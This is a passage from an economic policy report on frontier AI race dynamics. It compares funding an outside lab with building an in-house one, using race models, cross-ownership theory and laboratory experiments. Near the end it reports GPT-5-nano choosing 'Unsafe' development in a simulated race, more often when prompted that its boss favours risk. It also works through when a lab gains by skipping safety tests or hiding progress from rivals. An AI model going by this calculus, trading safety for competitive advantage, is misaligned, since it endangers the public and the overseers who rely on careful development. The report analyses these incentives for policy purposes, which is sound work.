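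Amazon's investment in Anthropic could therefore have brought AGI nearer and made it either safer or more dangerous, depending on how many serious competitors there were. It is hard to tell whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. Heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophe while spending billions on development. Firms would act this way if there were more competitors than the critical number, but so would people who expect AGI to go well in their own hands and badly in a rival's.

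There is another difficulty in applying this result. The economists give more resources to every firm, whereas a funder usually gives them to one or two. An uneven gift changes who is ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues showed why this can matter more than the total. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford just enough precautions that the second-placed team doesn't find it worthwhile to undercut it. The leader's safety level, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

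Δ / *e*,

where Δ is its lead and *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The lead uses the same units as safety, so a lead of 1 would let a team take every precaution and still finish level.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader takes 40% of the full precautions, and the risk of disaster is 60%. A funder that raises the lead to 0.7 lowers the risk to 30%. If the funder instead helps the second-placed team until it is only 0.1 behind, the risk rises to 90%, even though that team still loses.

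This result is a problem for the early defenders of Amazon's investment. OpenAI was ahead in September 2023, and money for Anthropic presumably narrowed that lead. In this model a smaller lead makes the leader less careful, even if the lab catching up is the more careful of the two. Anthropic's supporters could answer that only the winner's precautions count in the model, so closing the gap would be worth it if Anthropic then overtook OpenAI and built a large lead. But the model's teams differ only in capability, so it can't show how much the winner's character would matter. Money spent instead on an in-house lab far behind both companies would have left OpenAI's lead unchanged, at least for a time.

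Money for safety research looks better in most of these models, but Gan finds that labs offset part of the benefit by speeding up. If all three labs devote 25% of their compute to safety instead of 5%, they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because more safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. Under a common speed limit, the same safety work would lower it to 4%. A funder that insists on more safety work without limiting speed should probably expect a similar offset, though Gan's figures assume that every lab does more safety work, not only the funded one.

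### Whether a careful newcomer would help

A company that wants to build in-house could argue that a careful lab at the frontier would improve the race, and one result seems to support this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project designed for safety can make the world better off in some environments. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project offers a safer way to reach AGI and also leads private competitors to act more cautiously.

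Whether a careful private lab would have the same effect depends on why rivals respond to the public one. A government can design a project to put safety ahead of speed and doesn't need it to make money. A company builds an in-house lab to gain an advantage in its products or to stop depending on a supplier. If existing labs hurry because there is a prize for coming first, the new lab will have the same reason to hurry, whatever its managers intended at the start.

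The newcomer would also have to convince its rivals that it will stick to slower, safer development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain from a credible commitment of this kind, because competitors should then slow down as well. A promise isn't credible if the managers who made it can drop it when a rival releases a better model. The company could strengthen its promise, for example by giving outside evaluators the right to delay a release. But it could propose the same arrangement to a lab it funds, without adding a competitor.

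Gan's figures give a rough estimate of how much even a perfectly sincere newcomer could achieve. If one lab in a three-lab race commits to a research share of 0.06%, the level the whole industry would choose if it acted together, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. With only two labs in the race, the probability is 53%, so adding even a very careful third lab slightly raises the risk.

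Part of that difference comes from the way Gan divides the hazard. If each lab carries a fixed hazard instead, a race between two labs has a risk of about 56%, and adding the careful third lab barely changes that risk. Under either assumption, the third lab is so slow that the others hardly need to think about it as a competitor, so it does not make them more careful.

The public project does better in the other model probably because a careful competitor there has some chance of reaching AGI first, which ends the race. In Gan's model, each lab has to get through its own takeoff, and a careful lab doesn't make a careless lab's takeoff safer. The value of a careful in-house lab therefore depends on whether it can win while staying careful. A company with far more compute than anyone else might manage that, but one that starts two years behind and promises to go slowly probably would not.

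A company that buys an existing lab outright doesn't add a competitor, and one that closes its own lab after buying another removes one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can help in some environments. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. Applied to a single company, this would favour funding an existing lab over building a new one. But the suggestion is meant for governments, and a company that funds a lab can't keep other competitors out.

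### How rivals respond when one lab slows down

The case for funding a careful lab, like the case for building one, depends partly on the hope that other labs will follow its example. The models differ more on whether they would than on anything else.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams' capabilities are public, a leader that takes more precautions than its lead allows gives the second-placed team a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a credible slowdown by one firm leads the others to slow down too.

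Gan finds that rivals' response to one lab slowing down depends on the size of the prize. When one lab drops back, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But it is also in a closer contest with the remaining labs, where an extra month of speed can gain it more. In a nearly level race between *N* labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is less. This threshold is zero for two labs, so a rival always slows down somewhat too. For three labs it is 3, exactly the value Gan uses, so a small slowdown has no effect on the others. For four labs it is 8. A new in-house lab could therefore do harm that doesn't appear in the table above, by making the other labs less likely to follow one that slows down.

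With three labs, larger slowdowns by one lab have a limited effect. If one lab cuts its research share from 50% to 10%, the other two cut theirs to 46%. Even if that lab cuts its share to 0.06%, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the same limit applied to all three.

In all of these models, each lab chooses once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Only when the more capable firm is above the threshold can a disaster end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk may grow with the distance above it. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

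The firms can race, going at top speed whatever happens, or pace themselves. Under pacing, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Which strategy can last depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a measure of how much the danger lowers the value of racing from the safety threshold.

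- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level at the threshold can't pace forever, because each would gain by racing whatever the other did.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not, since a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

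Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm has a small lead and is exactly at the safety threshold. If it races at once against a rival that always races, its future is worth 0.345 times its current yearly profit, counting a year as the model's unit of time. If it slows down until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.340, because it has given up its lead for only a short period of safety. If the rival paces too after catching up, the same formula gives about 0.370. Whether the leader gains by slowing down therefore depends entirely on what the rival does after catching up.

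This suggests that a careful lab's influence depends more on what it and its rivals expect of each other than on how careful it is. A funder could in principle help, for instance by supporting a public commitment to match any rival that slows down. Building a new lab makes those expectations harder to form, since the existing labs don't yet know how the newcomer will act. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it doesn't show how much harder. But in their pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. A new in-house lab that followed this strategy would begin by racing, and the leader would have to give up its whole lead before the two could slow down together. The leader might well refuse if the gap was large or safety research was far behind.

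In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. With the same α and β, raising *g* from one half to three quarters halves both boundaries, to 0.25 and 0.5. This contrasts with Gan's finding that labs respond to better safety by going faster. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can follow a rising threshold together, while Gan's labs each choose a speed separately and cannot respond to one another.

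### Hidden progress

Labs often use new models internally before they release them, which gives a lab time to pull ahead unnoticed. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and release, and assume that a rival can see a model only after its release. If safety advances at half of top speed and the lag is six months, a lab that races secretly for that time gains a lead worth three months of work at top speed. Its rival then finds out and starts to race too, but the lead remains.

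This becomes more tempting as the lag grows. When effective hazard is low, pacing breaks down however short the lag, and when it is high, the firms can keep pacing with any lag. In between, they can keep pacing only up to a maximum lag, provided the risk of disaster stays below a certain ceiling however far ahead of safety they get. Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as an example of an outside organisation that could track a lab's internal research.

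Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, because a team that knows it has a close rival cuts its precautions. The results differ because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and can't punish or reward anyone later, so they can use information only to decide when to take a risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival accelerates, and the threat of a response deters the rival only if it expects its acceleration to be noticed. Frontier labs release new models several times a year and adjust their plans to one another, so their race seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

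Gan models an extreme case in which labs publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs would delay some findings and withhold others, which would bring back some of the competition.

Funding an outside lab may reveal more to rivals than building one in-house. An outside lab has to show investors what it is working on, so a funder that also runs its own frontier lab, such as Google, might learn early if the outside lab was speeding up. An in-house lab can get its budget without telling anyone outside the company, and rivals would have to guess its progress from its hiring, chip orders and next release.

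## What owning part of a rival does to the incentive to race

In the race models, a lab gains nothing when a rival wins. This changes under overlapping ownership, where a firm or investor owns part of two or more competitors. Google, for example, trains Gemini and owns 13.4% of Anthropic. If Gemini takes a customer from Claude, Google earns the profit on that customer but, as a shareholder, loses about 13 cents of every dollar Anthropic would have made. When Claude takes a customer from Gemini, Google recovers a little of the lost profit through its stake. The stake therefore makes beating Anthropic somewhat less valuable to Google.

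This matters for displacement because a company that can afford to fund both labs might still spend less on its own if winning matters less to it.

### Silent stakes and stakes with influence

A silent stake gives its owner a share of the profits but no say in decisions. It changes the owner's incentives but not those of the part-owned firm's managers. A stake with influence can also change how those managers behave. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, give the example of SoftBank's Vision Fund, which bought large stakes in rival ride-hailing companies and allegedly used its influence to reduce competition.

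Economists describe both kinds of stake by the weight a firm puts on a rival's profit. At 0 the firm ignores that profit, and at 1 it acts as if the two had merged. The formulas in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation* (Vives, 2020) show how much the weight depends on control. Suppose three firms each have a main owner with 70% of the shares, and each main owner also holds 15% of the other two firms. If the 15% holdings are silent, each main owner decides alone, and a dollar of a rival's profit counts for 15/70, or 0.21, of a dollar of the firm's own. If managers instead serve all three owners in proportion to their shares, the weight doubles to 0.43.

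With a one-sided silent stake like Google's, the funder gives the rival's profits a weight equal to its stake, so a 15% stake means a weight of 0.15. A funder with influence over the lab could make it hold back as well, if the funder wanted to protect its own models. But a funder that mainly wants new products to sell could use that influence to hurry the lab. What a funder can do depends on its contract.

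### When research also helps rivals

A firm that gives weight to its rivals' profits doesn't necessarily do less research. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, model identical firms that each choose how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers their costs. Because research spills over, each unit a firm does also lowers each rival's costs by as much as β units of the rival's own research would, where β is between 0 and 1. Each firm maximises its own profit plus λ times the profits of its rivals, and λ rises with overlapping ownership.

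A higher λ has two opposing effects on research. The firm produces less, because extra output would push down the price its rivals get. Lower costs are then worth less to it, since it saves money on fewer units, and it has less reason to do research. But the firm also starts to count the help that its research gives to rivals, which it used to ignore, and this is a reason to do more. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, López and Vives find that research increases with overlapping ownership only if

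β > 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *n* is the number of firms. With two firms, more than a third of the benefit has to spill over, and with three firms more than a quarter. Output increases too only if spillovers are larger still. In between, firms do more research but sell less. If demand is curved enough in the wrong direction, overlapping ownership lowers research whatever the spillovers.

López and Vives cite other economists' estimates that the average spillover in American industry is 0.4 to 0.5, with wide variation between industries. These estimates cover 1981 to 2001, so they don't show how large spillovers are among frontier labs. Labs hire each other's staff and study each other's products, which suggests large spillovers, but they also keep their newest methods private.

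Economists usually welcome the extra research because firms otherwise do too little of it, but it is less welcome in a race towards dangerous capabilities. If methods for making models more capable leak easily, a company that owns part of a rival has more reason to develop them. Likewise, a safety method that Anthropic could copy is worth more to Google if Google owns part of Anthropic.

In this model, profits rise with overlapping ownership at every level of spillovers. Companies therefore have a reason to buy stakes in one another whether this increases or reduces research, so a company's desire for a stake isn't evidence of either effect.

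### When only one side holds a stake

López and Vives assume that every firm is in the same position, but Google owns part of Anthropic and Anthropic owns no part of Google. *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation* (Shelegia and Spiegel, 2024) allows for one-sided stakes. In its model, each of two firms chooses its chance of achieving an innovation that removes its production costs. A higher chance costs more, and neither firm can use the other's research. If both succeed or both fail, they compete the price down until neither makes a profit, so a firm earns money only when it alone succeeds.

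In this model, a silent stake makes its holder invest less, because the holder's own success could wipe out profits it would otherwise have shared. The stake also makes the part-owned firm invest more, because that firm can charge more if it succeeds and the holder fails. In that case, the holder prefers sharing in the firm's profit to undercutting its price.

In an example worked from Shelegia and Spiegel's formulas, suppose the number of units sold is fixed and each firm would have a 33% chance of success if neither owned part of the other. If one firm then gets a silent 15% stake in the other, its own chance falls to 24% and the other firm's rises to 45%. The chance that at least one succeeds rises slightly, from 56% to 58%. But Shelegia and Spiegel find that total investment falls instead of rising when the firms hold such large stakes in each other that a sole innovator can already charge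 the monopoly price.

Applied to AI, this would mean that Google's stake slows Gemini's progress and speeds up Claude's. This resembles the diversion that Anthropic's early defenders hoped for. But the part-owned firm speeds up partly because it can raise its price when the investor stops undercutting it. Anthropic probably couldn't charge much more just because Google held back, since OpenAI and others sell similar models.

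### Evidence from experiments and real companies

Experiments suggest that owning a non-controlling stake in a rival can change how a firm behaves. Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) ran laboratory markets in which firms sold identical products and held equal stakes of this kind in each other. In one-shot games, average prices rose with the size of the stakes, and when the same participants met repeatedly, they colluded more with stakes than without. The experiment was about prices, though, and the firms had no research to cut back.

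Most of the evidence on real companies concerns investment funds that own shares in many competitors at once. In a much-discussed study reported by López and Vives, Azar and colleagues found that airline tickets on the average route cost about 10% more than they would without overlapping ownership. Several teams have disputed this result and a similar one for banks. Vives explains that the measure of concentration used in the airline and bank studies combines ownership with market shares, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ownership.

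Antón and colleagues tested the effect on innovation directly, using data on listed American companies from 1985 to 2015. They used shareholder records to calculate how much weight each company would put on every other company's profits if it acted in its owners' interests. They compared companies' patents to measure how similar their technology was, and the words in their business descriptions to measure how similar their products were. Their measures of innovation were research spending, patents weighted by how often later patents cited them, and the stock market's reaction to each patent.

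On average, common ownership had no clear relation to research spending or cited patents, and the stock market valued the patents of companies with more common ownership slightly less. But common ownership was associated with more innovation when companies were close in technology, and with less when they sold similar products. A company had about 0.7% more cited patents when the research of technologically close companies, weighted by common ownership, was 10% larger, and about 0.6% fewer when the same was true of companies with similar products. Antón and colleagues estimate that a typical increase in common ownership would be associated with more innovation at about half the companies and less at the other half.

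Frontier labs have similar technology and similar products, so we can't tell from the study whether common ownership would encourage or discourage their research overall. In Antón and colleagues' examples, IBM and Intel score 0.76 for similarity of technology but only 0.01 for similarity of products, on scales from 0 to 1, so common ownership should encourage their research. IBM and Apple score 0.64 and 0.65, which makes the effect harder to predict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are probably more like IBM and Apple.

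These are also correlations, and investors may choose companies for reasons related to the companies' research. To better isolate cause and effect, Antón and colleagues used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which combined the shareholdings of two large fund managers. They found some evidence that common ownership led to more patents among technologically close companies, but no effect on research spending. They found no robust evidence that it reduced innovation among product rivals, the effect that would slow a race. Lewellen and Lowry (2021), as summarised by Shelegia and Spiegel, similarly used mergers of financial institutions and found no significant effect on research spending.

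Competition authorities still take the possibility seriously. In its 2017 decision on the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, the European Commission expected common shareholders to weaken competition in innovation, though Shelegia and Spiegel note that it didn't formally rely on this argument. Someone worried about race dynamics might hope for the slower innovation that a regulator would count as a harm.

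Investors with real influence may act more deliberately. Antón and colleagues report that another team found that venture capital firms with stakes in several drug start-ups tended to withhold money from the lagging ones and redirect their research. This reduced duplicated work and made research more efficient. A technology company that owned part of a leading lab might treat its own lagging lab the same way, and would have more power to do so because it sets that lab's budget. So weak results for index funds don't necessarily mean that a stake has little effect on a company like Google.

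Cloud companies also supply the labs they fund. *Common Ownership along the Supply Chain and Supplier Innovations* (Chen, 2021) found that suppliers invested more in innovation when the same investors owned larger shares of both the suppliers and their customers. This link was stronger than the one for common ownership of competitors. If the finding carries over, a stake in Anthropic could encourage Amazon to develop better AI chips while making it less eager to develop rival models. Better chips would probably speed up both companies.

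### Adding a stake to the race model

None of these studies includes a catastrophe that would hit every firm. Gan's model does, but it has no overlapping ownership. The extension below is this report's own. It supposes that one of *N* evenly matched labs holds a silent stake α in one rival. Without the stake, the lab's racing hurdle, the cut in hazard it demands for a month of delay, is *Nr* + κπ(*N* − 1). With it, the hurdle becomes

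[*Nr* + κπ(*N* − 1 − α)] / (1 + α).

The stake leaves the impatience term, *Nr*, unchanged but shrinks the prize term. A lab that speeds up takes some chance of winning from each of its *N* − 1 rivals, but it bears a fraction α of the loss at the lab it partly owns. With a 15% stake, two rivals count as 1.85. The divisor is 1 + α because a catastrophe would destroy both the lab's own future and the value of its stake, so with that stake it stands to lose 15% more from the same hazard.

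With Gan's values of *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25% a month and κπ = 3.75% a month, the top of the fraction is 0.75% + 3.75% × 1.85, or about 7.7%. Dividing by 1.15 gives a hurdle of 6.7% a month, compared with 8.3% without the stake. About two thirds of the fall comes from the divisor, so the shared danger lowers the hurdle more here than the wish not to take business from a part-owned rival does.

| Silent stake in one rival | Gain from speeding up (top of the fraction) | Divisor | Hurdle per month |
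|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 1.00 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 8.1% | 1.05 | 7.7% |
| 15% | 7.7% | 1.15 | 6.7% |
| 30% | 7.1% | 1.30 | 5.5% |

Google is the closest real-world match because its own models are at the frontier. Its 13.4% stake in Anthropic would give it a hurdle of 6.8%. Stakes in several rivals add up, so owning 10% of one lab and 5% of another has the same effect as owning 15% of one. If a lab counted both rivals' payoffs fully as its own, its hurdle would fall to 0.25%, the same level at which Gan's three labs would stop if they chose one speed together.

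The fall from 8.3% to 6.7% could slow the lab a good deal. Gan's calibrations imply that a month of delay is worth about 6.8% when a lab uses 25% of its compute for research. If the other two labs kept using 50%, the lab with the stake would cut its research compute from 50% to somewhat below 25%. The probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 72%, because the other two would still be racing. The lab's expected payoff would rise by little more than 1%, so fairly small factors outside the model could cancel the effect.

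All of this describes one lab's incentive while its rivals' speeds stay fixed, not a new equilibrium in which the rivals could adjust their speeds too.

### Where the effect is weak or absent

The funded lab's own incentive does not change in this calculation. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it has as much reason to beat Gemini as it did before Google invested. If the funded lab is the faster or less careful of the two, slowing the funder's lab may achieve little.

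Owning part of Anthropic gives Google a reason to slow Gemini, but when Google buys new shares from Anthropic, Anthropic gets cash for chips and may speed up. Since Anthropic's public offering, Google could in principle buy shares from other investors instead. It would then have the same reason to slow Gemini without giving Anthropic any money, though the extra demand might make it easier for Anthropic to sell new shares later. Most of the large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic gave the labs new money or compute, so they had both effects.

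A stake can't slow down a funder that has no lab of its own, but it might discourage the funder from starting one. In the model, the effect is proportionally larger for a company that is behind. For a lab two years behind two rivals that are level with each other, owning 15% of one of them lowers the hurdle from about 4.6% a month to about 3.3%. That is a 29% drop, compared with 19% for a lab that is level with its rivals, because a share of a leader is worth more relative to the laggard's own prospects. However, a company may also want its own models so that it doesn't depend on a supplier, and a silent stake doesn't remove that reason to build.

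The calculation also assumes that whoever sets the in-house lab's pace cares about the parent company's shares in a rival. The researchers and managers who run the lab may care more about their own models, especially if their bonuses and reputations depend on those models. Vives cites evidence that managers' pay depends less on their own firm's performance in industries with more common ownership. A funder could similarly tie its lab leaders' pay to the value of the whole company, or it could give the lab less compute.

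## What experiments show about competitors who start behind

A company that builds its own frontier lab usually enters the race behind the leaders. Formal models assume that a lab in that position chooses its best strategy. People who are behind may instead take reckless risks to catch up, or give up while they could still win. Experiments have tested for both reactions in games with real money, though mostly not in the same game.

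### A game of safe and unsafe development

The experiment closest to an AI race came out in July 2026. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website that offers paid studies, and paired them to race against each other, each running an imaginary company. Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were South African.

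In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe simultaneously, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

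Unsafe choices also raised the winner's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each pair. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

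From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han recorded before collecting data failed. Players were no more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and people who had accepted bigger gambles in a separate, earlier task did not choose Unsafe more often. The 10% group was added later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the three groups don't differ significantly.

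### Reactions to the rival and to the gap

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In one of their simpler regressions, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4.

The fullest regression also shows how a player's position mattered. The table below applies its coefficients to a player assumed to choose Unsafe half the time when the two companies are level and both have just chosen Safe. The other figures depend on that assumption.

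| Moves in the last round | Chance of Unsafe, one step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both Unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

After a round in which both chose Safe, being a step behind raises the chance of an Unsafe choice from 50% to 57%. An Unsafe move by the opponent raises it about twice as much, to 65%. But among players who have just chosen Unsafe, those who are ahead are more likely to choose it again than those who are behind.

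The effect of being behind is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out each player's first move. A simpler regression, which assumes that position matters equally in all four situations, suggests that players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often. The study's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The evidence that players react to their opponent's moves is better. But in the preplanned analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, an Unsafe move raises the odds of an Unsafe reply by only about a third, and the effect narrowly misses significance. Part of the apparent reaction may come from some pairs being more reckless throughout.

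It is also unclear whether trailing players were trying to catch up. Both players started level, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the opponent. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. A player's position therefore depended partly on how careful that player had already been, whereas a late entrant is behind before it makes its first decision.

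The rules also gave losers no reason to be careful. If the maximum risk is 60% and the race lasts nine rounds, one more Unsafe choice by a player who is going to win anyway adds 6.7 percentage points to the risk of losing more than 100 units. That is an expected loss of about 7 units, for a gain of 1.4. A player who is sure to lose gets the extra 1.4 units without any risk. Some trailing players may have chosen Unsafe because they had stopped trying to win.

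### Four simple strategies

To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, a simulated population whose members copy strategies that earn more. It extends an earlier model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, and has four strategies:

- always choose Safe
- always choose Unsafe
- open with Safe, then copy the opponent's last move
- open with Unsafe, then copy the opponent's last move.

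A member who compares strategies with another member switches to the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β*D*)),

where *D* is how much more the other strategy earns and β is how strongly members respond to earnings. Members also switch at random now and then. When β is 2, they nearly always copy a strategy that earns clearly more. Always choosing Unsafe then becomes the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, opening with Unsafe and then copying at 60%, and opening with Safe and then copying at 90%.

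Pham and colleagues report that with β at 2, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three groups. Real players' choices were far from these predictions. The best fit has a β of only 0.01, at which members adopt a strategy that earns 50 units more just 62% of the time, and a random switching rate of 5%. So much randomness pulls the predictions towards the middle, where the data are, so the fit is weak evidence that people used these strategies. The model also can't test whether falling behind makes people reckless, because none of its four strategies depends on the size of the gap.

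Being second does have an advantage in the model. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe and then copies the opponent stays half a step behind to the end. At a maximum risk of 90%, this player earns 16.6 units on average, while the opponent wins the race but earns only 11.8 because it usually loses everything. Choosing Unsafe from the start would lead to a tie and earn the player 6.8. A late entrant might prefer to follow closely if accidents mostly hurt whoever is in front, but not if an accident would hurt everyone.

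### Races in which players can give up

Players in the AI race game couldn't give up, because even the Safe option moved them forward for free. In laboratory patent races, every advance costs money, so players can give up by not paying. These races have no safety choice, so they measure how much effort players make but not how careful they are.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 two-player races. The first player to collect 16 points of knowledge won 20 units, worth five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two for 0.8. If both players bought points, each got one extra, representing knowledge that leaks between competitors. In most races, one player began two or four points ahead. Everyone played from both positions, so starting behind was unrelated to how a person liked to play.

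In theory, a player who is two or more points behind should stop investing at once, and the leader should then advance slowly and cheaply. The table shows what people did when the gap at the start of a round was two to four points. The last column gives the two players' combined average number of points bought, out of a possible four.

| Gap | Trailing player buys nothing | Trailing player buys two points | Leader buys two points | Points bought by both |
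|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 61% | 73% | 3.1 |
| 3 points | 33% | 47% | 44% | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 53% | 31% | 51% | 2.3 |

At a gap of two, most trailing players spent heavily to catch up when they should have quit. Just over half bought nothing at a gap of four, and 94% bought nothing at five or more. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so trying to catch up rarely worked. But it was expensive for both sides, because leaders also spent the most when the gap was smallest.

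Other experiments mostly support the finding that close races are the most intense. *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2006) found that investment was highest when rivals were close. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (2010), by the same researchers, reported that repeated races usually ended with one player entrenched in the lead. Kassab and Xie also describe work by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition made level firms invest more and lagging firms less. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001), one of the earliest patent-race experiments, is a partial exception because it found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind.

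### When a late entrant would quit or gamble

The patent races suggest that a late entrant is likely to quit if the gap is large, each step is expensive and second place pays nothing. In theory, a fixed deadline has a similar effect. In the contests that *To Fight or to Give Up?* (2022) analyses, effort is high while two players are level and collapses once one takes the lead. Frontier labs have no fixed deadline, and a lab in third place can still sell its models, so trailing labs have more reason to keep going than Kassab and Xie's players did.

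Leaks from competitors may also help keep a late entrant in the race. In Kassab and Xie's races, trailing players bought about one point more after a round in which knowledge had leaked to them. Part of this is probably habit, because knowledge leaked only when both players were already investing. But a new lab that can learn from its rivals' products and former staff should find it cheaper to keep competing.

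A late entrant that stays in the race may still have to choose between steady work and a gamble. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews models firms that can innovate in a standard way or a "crazy" one. When the crazy way becomes cheaper, a follower tries harder if it is far behind and less hard if it is close. A lab that is years behind might therefore gamble on an unusual method, which need not be dangerous, but it might also gamble by skipping tests.

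A lab benefits on average from skipping tests if the added chance of winning, times the prize, exceeds the added chance of an accident, times what the accident would cost the lab. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and skipping tests raises a late entrant's chance of winning from 5% to 15% and its chance of a serious accident by 20 percentage points. The expected gain is 10. The added accident risk would cost a start-up with 20 at stake an average of 4, so it would benefit from skipping tests, but a large company with 200 at stake would lose an average of 40 and would not benefit.

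On this reasoning, an in-house lab should be more careful than a struggling start-up, because its parent has more to lose. But the people who run the lab may have less reason to be careful if the parent will close it unless it catches up. They could then lose their jobs whether they stay behind or cause an accident, and most of the harm from an accident would fall on others.

### From players to companies

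The games show how people tend to react to a gap or a rival's move, and a company's leaders may react the same way. But we can't use the games to estimate how often a real lab would skip a test. Two pounds is a tiny stake, and a setback in the AI race game hurt only the player who caused it. Companies also make decisions through managers, lawyers and a board, who may restrain or encourage each other.

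All of these races for human players that describe their set-up had two competitors, so they can't show what happens when a company adds another. Pham and colleagues ran the AI race game with three to five AI models as players. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players. It chose Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). When the instructions described the company's boss as a keen risk-taker, this reversed, to 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. These results are weak evidence about companies because they depend so much on a line of instructions.

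The games also had no funders, so nobody could pay for another player's moves or own a share of a rival's prize. To compare funding with building, an experimenter could give some players a random head start, let anyone quit, and add a wealthy player who must either back someone already in the race or enter it from behind.

### Money for a trailing lab

Even without such a test, the patent races suggest that the size of the gap matters for both choices. An in-house lab that starts far behind might quit, although a rich parent can keep funding it long after a player in Kassab and Xie's game would have stopped. The race would intensify if the lab got close.

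Funding an outside lab can close a gap in the same way, as Amazon's money for Anthropic presumably did in 2023. In Kassab and Xie's races, the two players together bought over a third more points when the gap was two than when it was four. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro similarly concluded from theory that both competitors work harder when the follower catches up with the leader.

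Funding a lab that already leads should make its rivals more likely to give up, because it widens the gap between them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead also lets the leader take more precautions. Both are reasons to fund the leader instead of a close rival.

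## What the investment contracts give the funder

Real funders usually negotiate terms beyond a silent stake, such as sales of computing power, early access to models and conditions on later payments. Most of these contracts are secret, but parts of several have become public through a US government study of early deals and the documents Anthropic filed before going public in November 2026.

### A government study of three partnerships

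*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law in the United States and can order companies to answer questions even when it has no particular case against them. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide their partnership contracts, the reasons behind them, and documents showing how far each company influenced its partner's decisions about products, prices and staff. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the report came out in January 2025.

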